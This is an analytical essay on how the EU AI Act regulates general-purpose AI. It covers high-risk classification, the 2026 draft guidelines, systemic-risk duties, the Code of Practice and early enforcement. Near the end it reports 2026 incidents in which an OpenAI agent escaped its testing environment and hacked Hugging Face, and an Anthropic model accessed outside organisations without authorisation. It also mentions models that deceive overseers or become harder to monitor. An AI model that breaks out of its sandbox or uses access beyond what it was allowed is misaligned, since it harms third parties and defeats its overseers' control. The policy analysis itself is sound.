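Suppose a small firm builds a tool that scores CVs by sending them to another company's language model. Like other hiring software, the tool is high-risk. Having a recruiter approve every score would not change that, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems rather than grounds for exempting them.

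If a rejected applicant complains, the firm needs logs to reconstruct what happened. Muller thought downstream firms could not provide them unless the model provider had built in the capability. That is an exaggeration for this tool, because the firm can store each CV, its own instructions to the model and the resulting score. But it does need the provider to tell it which version of the model produced the score, and it cannot record what happened inside the model.

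Muller's argument is more convincing on data. The firm can send the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. But if it finds a bias, it cannot inspect or correct the provider's training text. Only the provider can document that text and warn, for example, that it contains few CVs from outside the United States.

The tool must also let recruiters understand and overrule a score. Muller believed that technical means of oversight would most likely have to be built into the core model. The firm can easily add a button that rejects a score, but it can't make the model produce a reliable explanation of why it gave an applicant a lower score.

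So the firm needs information and some technical features from the model provider. A duty to supply only these might be enough, so the firm's need alone doesn't justify holding the provider to all of the high-risk requirements.

### The objections

Muller conceded that, under her proposal, general-purpose systems might always have to meet the high-risk rules, even for harmless uses, but she argued that this would improve their overall quality and reliability. Perhaps it would, but her proposal gives up the Act's central idea of reserving strict rules for uses that can seriously hurt people. The word "reasonably" was supposed to limit the proposal, but it excludes very little when a model can attempt almost any task involving text.

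The law professor Philipp Hacker, who gave evidence for the same Bundestag hearing, wanted to regulate specific uses instead. His *Expert Testimony on Generative AI* (2023) quotes at length from *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, which he wrote with Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer. In their summary of the paper for Oxford Law Blogs (2023), the three called it unrealistic to expect ChatGPT's developers to anticipate and reduce every risk in every conceivable high-risk use. They argued that developers would spend their time on risks that might never arise, and that the market would become still more concentrated if only large companies could afford this work.

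Hacker proposed three layers of rules. All models would have to follow transparency rules and existing laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination. Risk management would be required only for specific high-risk uses, and firms along the supply chain would have a right to the information they needed to comply.

Muller's test covers only foreseeable uses, so she had asked for less than Hacker's objection assumes. Scoring CVs is one such use, and a model provider can check whether its model treats applicants differently because of their names, even if it doesn't know who the employers are. But the provider cannot know the job, the pass mark or what a recruiter does with the score, so it can manage only part of the risk.

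Muller and Hacker also differ on which small firms need protection. Muller was thinking of firms that build on large models, while Hacker was thinking of firms that develop models. Far more firms build on models than develop them, which favours Muller's view, but her proposal would help the firms that build on models only if enough model providers could afford to comply.

By October 2023, negotiators were considering tiered rules, with common duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for "very capable" models and for general-purpose systems used at large scale. Google objected in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It argued that the tiers overlapped and were not clearly defined, so companies would not know which rules applied. It wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, with a code of practice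 for developers of the most advanced models. This would have moved much of the work from Google, which sells such models, to its customers.

Google also rejected the number of users as a measure of risk, because a model with few users can do great damage in a critical sector and millions of people may use another for trivial tasks. This is a fair reply to Muller's worry about single points of failure, though Google conceded that wider use might make harm from known risks more likely. It recommended judging models by testing their performance, as crash tests do for cars. The comparison fits Muller's argument fairly well, since car manufacturers have to plan for crashes that nobody intends.

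### Separate duties for model providers

Muller suspected that the high-risk rules would not be enough for the newest models. She suggested further requirements on intellectual property, manipulation, autonomy and unexpected behaviour. One of her examples was BabyAGI, a program that used GPT-4 to split a goal into tasks and carry them out. It started several instances of GPT-4, which she saw as "a form of autonomous replication". That stretches the term, because the program only sent requests to a model that OpenAI was running and did not copy the model.

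In her Bundestag evidence, Muller argued against a separate status for foundation models but welcomed the separate duties that the European Parliament's committees had just proposed for them. She objected to separate treatment mainly where it meant lower standards, and these duties were demanding. Under Parliament's draft Article 28b, every provider of a foundation model would have had to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, examine its data for bias, keep the model safe and secure throughout its life, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Hacker complained that this in effect made all foundation models high-risk. If he was right, the draft would have given Muller much of what she wanted without formally classifying the models as high-risk.

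The final Act kept the separate regime but made it much lighter for most models. It regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). A model is the trained core, such as GPT-4, while a system is the product built around it, such as ChatGPT, and only a system can be high-risk.

Article 53 requires model providers to:

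- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request
- inform firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content they used for training

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is among the most capable. Article 55 adds risk assessment and cybersecurity duties only for the most capable models, although Parliament had wanted such duties for all foundation models.

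The firm with the CV tool is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the high-risk requirements itself. Article 53 entitles it to some of the information it needs, including the type and origin of the model's training data. The article does not require the model provider to build in logging or means of oversight, or to reduce bias in the data. This division of duties is closer to Hacker's layers than to Muller's proposal.

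Article 25 fills part of the gap by requiring the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs. A small firm will have little bargaining power, as Muller had warned. Parliament wanted to protect small firms from unfair terms imposed by suppliers, but the final Act only lets the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, recommend voluntary contract terms.

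Under Article 25, a user can also become a provider. If an employer sets up a general chatbot that was not already high-risk to rank applicants, the employer may have changed the chatbot's intended purpose and so become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then share information with the employer and assist it, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

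### The 2026 draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, reopened the question. Under paragraph 12, a general-purpose system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies particularly where such uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes that use.

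The phrase is Muller's, but the draft's rule is narrower than hers. Under her proposal, a foreseeable high-risk use was enough to put general-purpose AI in the high-risk category, while the draft lets providers stay out of it by clearly excluding such uses in all their materials. The member states' 2022 text had a similar exemption. The draft's rule also applies to systems, so it could cover a chatbot that employers use directly, but probably not the model behind the CV tool.

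Even so, it could affect many products. In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper reads paragraph 12 as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. The firm notes that many providers explicitly advertise their products for recruitment and other sensitive fields.

Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups objected during the consultation, which closed on 23 July. The software lobby BSA made the most detailed case, arguing in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that paragraph 12 replaces a test of purpose with a test of capability, because no provider can technically rule out every high-risk use. This overstates what the paragraph demands. It concerns how providers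 present and limit their systems, and does not require them to make every high-risk use impossible. BSA made a better point in its response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), which asked the Commission for examples of sufficient contractual limits.

In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, a member of the AI Act's Advisory Forum who writes as abeldantas defended the paragraph. Companies already train their models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and abeldantas argues that they can therefore block high-risk uses too. But hiring uses are harder to block, because a request to assess a stranger's CV looks much like a request to improve one's own. In the same post, abeldantas argues for applying the high-risk rules and the rules for the most capable models in parallel. Muller had similarly told the Bundestag in 2023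 that a risk-based approach and an analysis of systemic risk could work together.

The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act. BSA was still lobbying against the draft in September 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

BSA also argues that paragraph 12 conflicts with Article 25, which already makes whoever changes a system's purpose responsible for the result. The two are compatible, since Article 25 would still apply to systems whose providers had excluded high-risk uses. Together, though, they give a chatbot company a reason to forbid hiring uses in all its materials, because it can then avoid both the high-risk category and the duty to assist. An employer that ranks applicants with the chatbot anyway could then have all the duties of a provider and no right under Article 25 to the company's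 help.

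## Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The extra duties in Article 55 of the AI Act apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. This is a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It comes from the abilities of the most capable models and can spread through the many products built on them. For example, a model could make it easier to develop a biological weapon.

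### Which models the rules cover

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent impact. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimates that training on that scale costs tens of millions of euros.

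A common rule of thumb gives the approximate amount:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. With 405 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, the total is about 3.6 × 10^25, well above it. The smaller model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

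A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as test results, the number of users and the tools the model can use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation by voting, by simple majority, to send the Commission an alert.

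### ALLAI's 2024 submission

In September 2024, ALLAI answered a Commission consultation on the planned Code of Practice. It mainly argued that the Act covers a model's capability and reach but leaves out its generality. Capability is how well a model does a particular task, while generality is how well it performs across many tasks, including ones its developers never planned for. Developers can test only the uses they think of, so the more general a model is, the more of its behaviour goes untested. ALLAI recommended tests such as Skill-Mix, which checks whether a model can do something new by combining skills it has learned.

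The Act takes some account of generality. Annex XIII, which guides the Commission's designations, mentions how many tasks a model can do without further training and how well it adapts to new ones. But these criteria matter only when the Commission is considering a designation. Once a model has crossed the compute threshold, its duties are the same however general it is.

ALLAI also wanted providers to assess abilities that a model might develop later. Tests before release can miss abilities that appear only when people use the model in a new setting or when its provider updates it. It is hard to see how a provider could measure an ability that does not exist yet. More practically, ALLAI suggested that providers forecast risks over several years, add up small harms that accumulate, and tell the authorities when new evidence makes an earlier assessment out of date.

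In its submission, ALLAI asked for a longer list of systemic risks, including job displacement, the loss of skills, environmental damage, unfair competition and dependence on a few models. It linked the last of these to the problem of homogeneity. It also warned that providers could become "too big to fail", as banks had before the 2008 financial crisis. These are real concerns, but a single provider can do little about most of them. ALLAI thought providers should control the pace at which they release models and ensure that no model becomes too dominant. That would require a successful company to hold back its own product, and preventing dominance is a job for competition authorities.

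ALLAI's doubts about compute as a measure have held up well. It argued that better designs and training methods could make models more capable without more computation, and developers have since learned to train equally capable models with far less. Many models also improve when they compute for longer before answering, and the training total doesn't include that computation. The Act's definition is also a problem because it compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time. A cheap model that matches the best models of 2024 may no longer count as having high-impact capabilities, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker as they were.

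ALLAI's doubts about progress have proved largely mistaken. It cited research suggesting that larger models were bringing diminishing returns, and that scale alone might not give language models advanced reasoning. Models have since become able to plan and carry out long technical tasks, and in 2026 some of them broke into other companies' computer systems. New training methods contributed to this, so scale alone may not have been enough, but progress did not stall. ALLAI showed more foresight in the submission's list of sources of risk, which included models that deceive the people overseeing them and sudden jumps in ability when developers use AI to improve AI.

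### How the Code works

The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how providers can meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter is for those whose models have systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

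Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs turned comments from about 1,000 participants into a text. Muller took part as a selected expert and presented ALLAI's views to the working groups several times, according to *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI's August 2025 review of the final version. She focused on the safety chapter, where ALLAI wanted more attention to fundamental rights.

Before a major decision such as releasing a model, a company that has signed the chapter must:

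1. identify the systemic risks the model could pose and describe how each might lead to harm
2. analyse them, for instance by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria from its own safety framework
4. reduce any unacceptable risk before going further
5. report its assessment and safeguards to the AI Office

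Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into well-defended networks. It would estimate how much this helps an attacker and compare the result with its criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk was too high, it could give access only to security firms it had vetted and then reassess the risk. After release, it would have two days to report an incident in which the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

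Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all.

### ALLAI's verdict

ALLAI called the Code a "broadly positive step" and was most pleased with its treatment of fundamental rights. Earlier drafts had divided systemic risks into "selected" and "other" ones and put most threats to fundamental rights in the less important group. The final text dropped these labels, and ALLAI concluded that the Code no longer treats such threats as secondary.

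The final Code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and surveillance are not on that list. A company must consider fundamental rights when it looks for other risks, but it has more freedom to conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to them.

ALLAI's criticism of the rules on outside evaluation is well founded. The Code requires independent experts to evaluate a model, but a company can skip this if it declares the model "similarly safe" to one already on the market, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators. ALLAI objected that similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses them and how. An exemption makes sense for a minor update, but here the company that wants to avoid evaluation also makes the case for the exemption.

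ALLAI also complained about how the Code was drafted. After a few rounds of open feedback, the organisers held several closed workshops with model providers. In ALLAI's view, the Code largely formalises what companies already did under policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Those policies were an obvious place to start, though, since few other methods existed. And a company that signs the Code can no longer quietly drop its policy, because the AI Office can check whether it keeps its commitments.

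A later analysis supports ALLAI's broader point that the Code leaves too much to companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. They use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office has difficulty comparing their results.

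### Can a systemic risk be acceptable?

The review's central objection is that companies may sort systemic risks into tiers and decide for themselves which are acceptable. ALLAI considers all systemic risks "inherently unacceptable".

Taken literally, this would rule out releasing any advanced model, because models above the compute threshold are presumed to have systemic risk and no safeguard can reduce the chance of serious harm to zero. ALLAI does not ask for a ban on such models.

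The Act doesn't take this position either. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and mitigation usually leaves some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. For high-risk systems, Article 9 explicitly requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable". In 2023, Muller had wanted to apply that article to general-purpose AI. ALLAI's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act by introducing acceptable systemic risks is therefore weak. It also conflicts with ALLAI's 2024 submission, which stressed the importance of setting "appropriate risk thresholds and tolerance levels", because a tolerance level is a level of acceptable risk.

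ALLAI may have meant something narrower. It wrote that it could see only commercial reasons for releasing a model that had proved able to ease the development of weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, escape human control, spread discrimination or enable large cyberattacks. This is persuasive for a model that would help anyone build such a weapon, but less so for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses. Safeguards may also reliably keep a model's dangerous knowledge from users, so the decision to release it should depend on the risk that remains with those safeguards in place.

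ALLAI's best argument concerns who decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. A drug company cannot approve its own medicine, however careful its trials, but under the Code an AI company writes the criteria, tests its model against them and decides whether it has passed. One company might hold back a model that gives useful help to trained biologists, while a competitor might act only if the model also helped amateurs. The stricter company would lose customers, so both have a reason to be lenient. Common limits set by a public authority would solve much of this, and ALLAI could support them without claiming that every systemic risk is unacceptable.

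Since the Code does allow acceptable risks, ALLAI wants providers at least to show what public benefit a model serves and why they are releasing it despite the risk. This would be useful, because the Code's criteria concern how large a risk is, not whether it is worth taking. A company whose model was more dangerous than existing ones and only slightly better would struggle to justify releasing it. But almost any general-purpose model can help with medical research, so most companies could easily name a benefit. The demand would change little unless the AI Office could reject a poor justification, and ALLAI does not propose giving it that power.

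### Two errors in the review

ALLAI contradicts itself about whether companies must report on a model before releasing it. It first explains, correctly, that they must send the AI Office a model report before putting a model on the market. Later it writes that the Code "does not require model-specific reporting before deployment" and that companies need only notify the AI Office of training runs. Commitment 7 of the Code requires a report on each model before release, although a company that has sent an interim version may get up to 15 more working days to send the full one. The company does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval before release.

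The review also attributes the presumption at 10^25 FLOP to guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. The presumption is in Article 51 of the Act, as ALLAI had written in 2024. The mistake matters because ALLAI then asks for regular updates to the Code as a remedy for an outdated threshold. Updating the Code would not change the threshold, which the Commission can amend only through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

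### Meta's refusal

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also said it would slow the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

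Meta's statement did not identify the measures it objected to, so its main charge is hard to assess. The European Commission had said beforehand that the Code could include additional reporting and a role for outside parties where providers needed these to comply with the Act. Refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from Article 55. In its review, ALLAI notes that Muller publicly addressed Meta's claims, but does not repeat what she said. ALLAI and Meta both argued that the Code departed from the Act, but ALLAI said it allowed too much risk, while Meta said it required too much of developers.

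### Models used only inside companies

ALLAI warned in 2025 that a dangerous model could cause harm without being on sale. Someone could leak it, an employee could misuse it, or a company could test it in conditions that did not reflect the real world.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both incidents happened much as ALLAI had feared, but it is unclear whether the Act covers them. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption excludes testing.

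Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's development. The European Commission reconciles the two by holding that some duties apply during development if the provider intends to release the model. This does not settle which duties apply to models a company never means to sell. A recital exempts some purely internal uses, but not when the model has systemic risk, so a company that uses such a model in its own operations may still be covered. The law is least clear about models that never leave testing.

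### Enforcement since August 2026

The Article 55 duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, access models, order a provider to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate to advise on its testing of models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

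The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia reportedly received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In September a Commission spokesman reminded developers that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (full statement in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

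Constantin, citing Euronews, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Two of ALLAI's complaints from 2025, about outside evaluation and models inside companies, were therefore among the first things the AI Office examined.

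In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December it was still assessing their replies, and formal investigations could begin that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

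The AI Office may lack the staff to check what companies tell it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups warned that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including how much computation they have used and how their models performed in tests.

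The Code itself does not appear to have changed since July 2025, although its drafters meant it to evolve. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how companies should apply Commitment 8 of the existing text. Under this commitment, a company must decide who oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that it is effective. ALLAI had praised these internal rules in 2025. The study offers companies a detailed checklist for dividing up the responsibilities, but leaves them to set the tiers and acceptance criteria.
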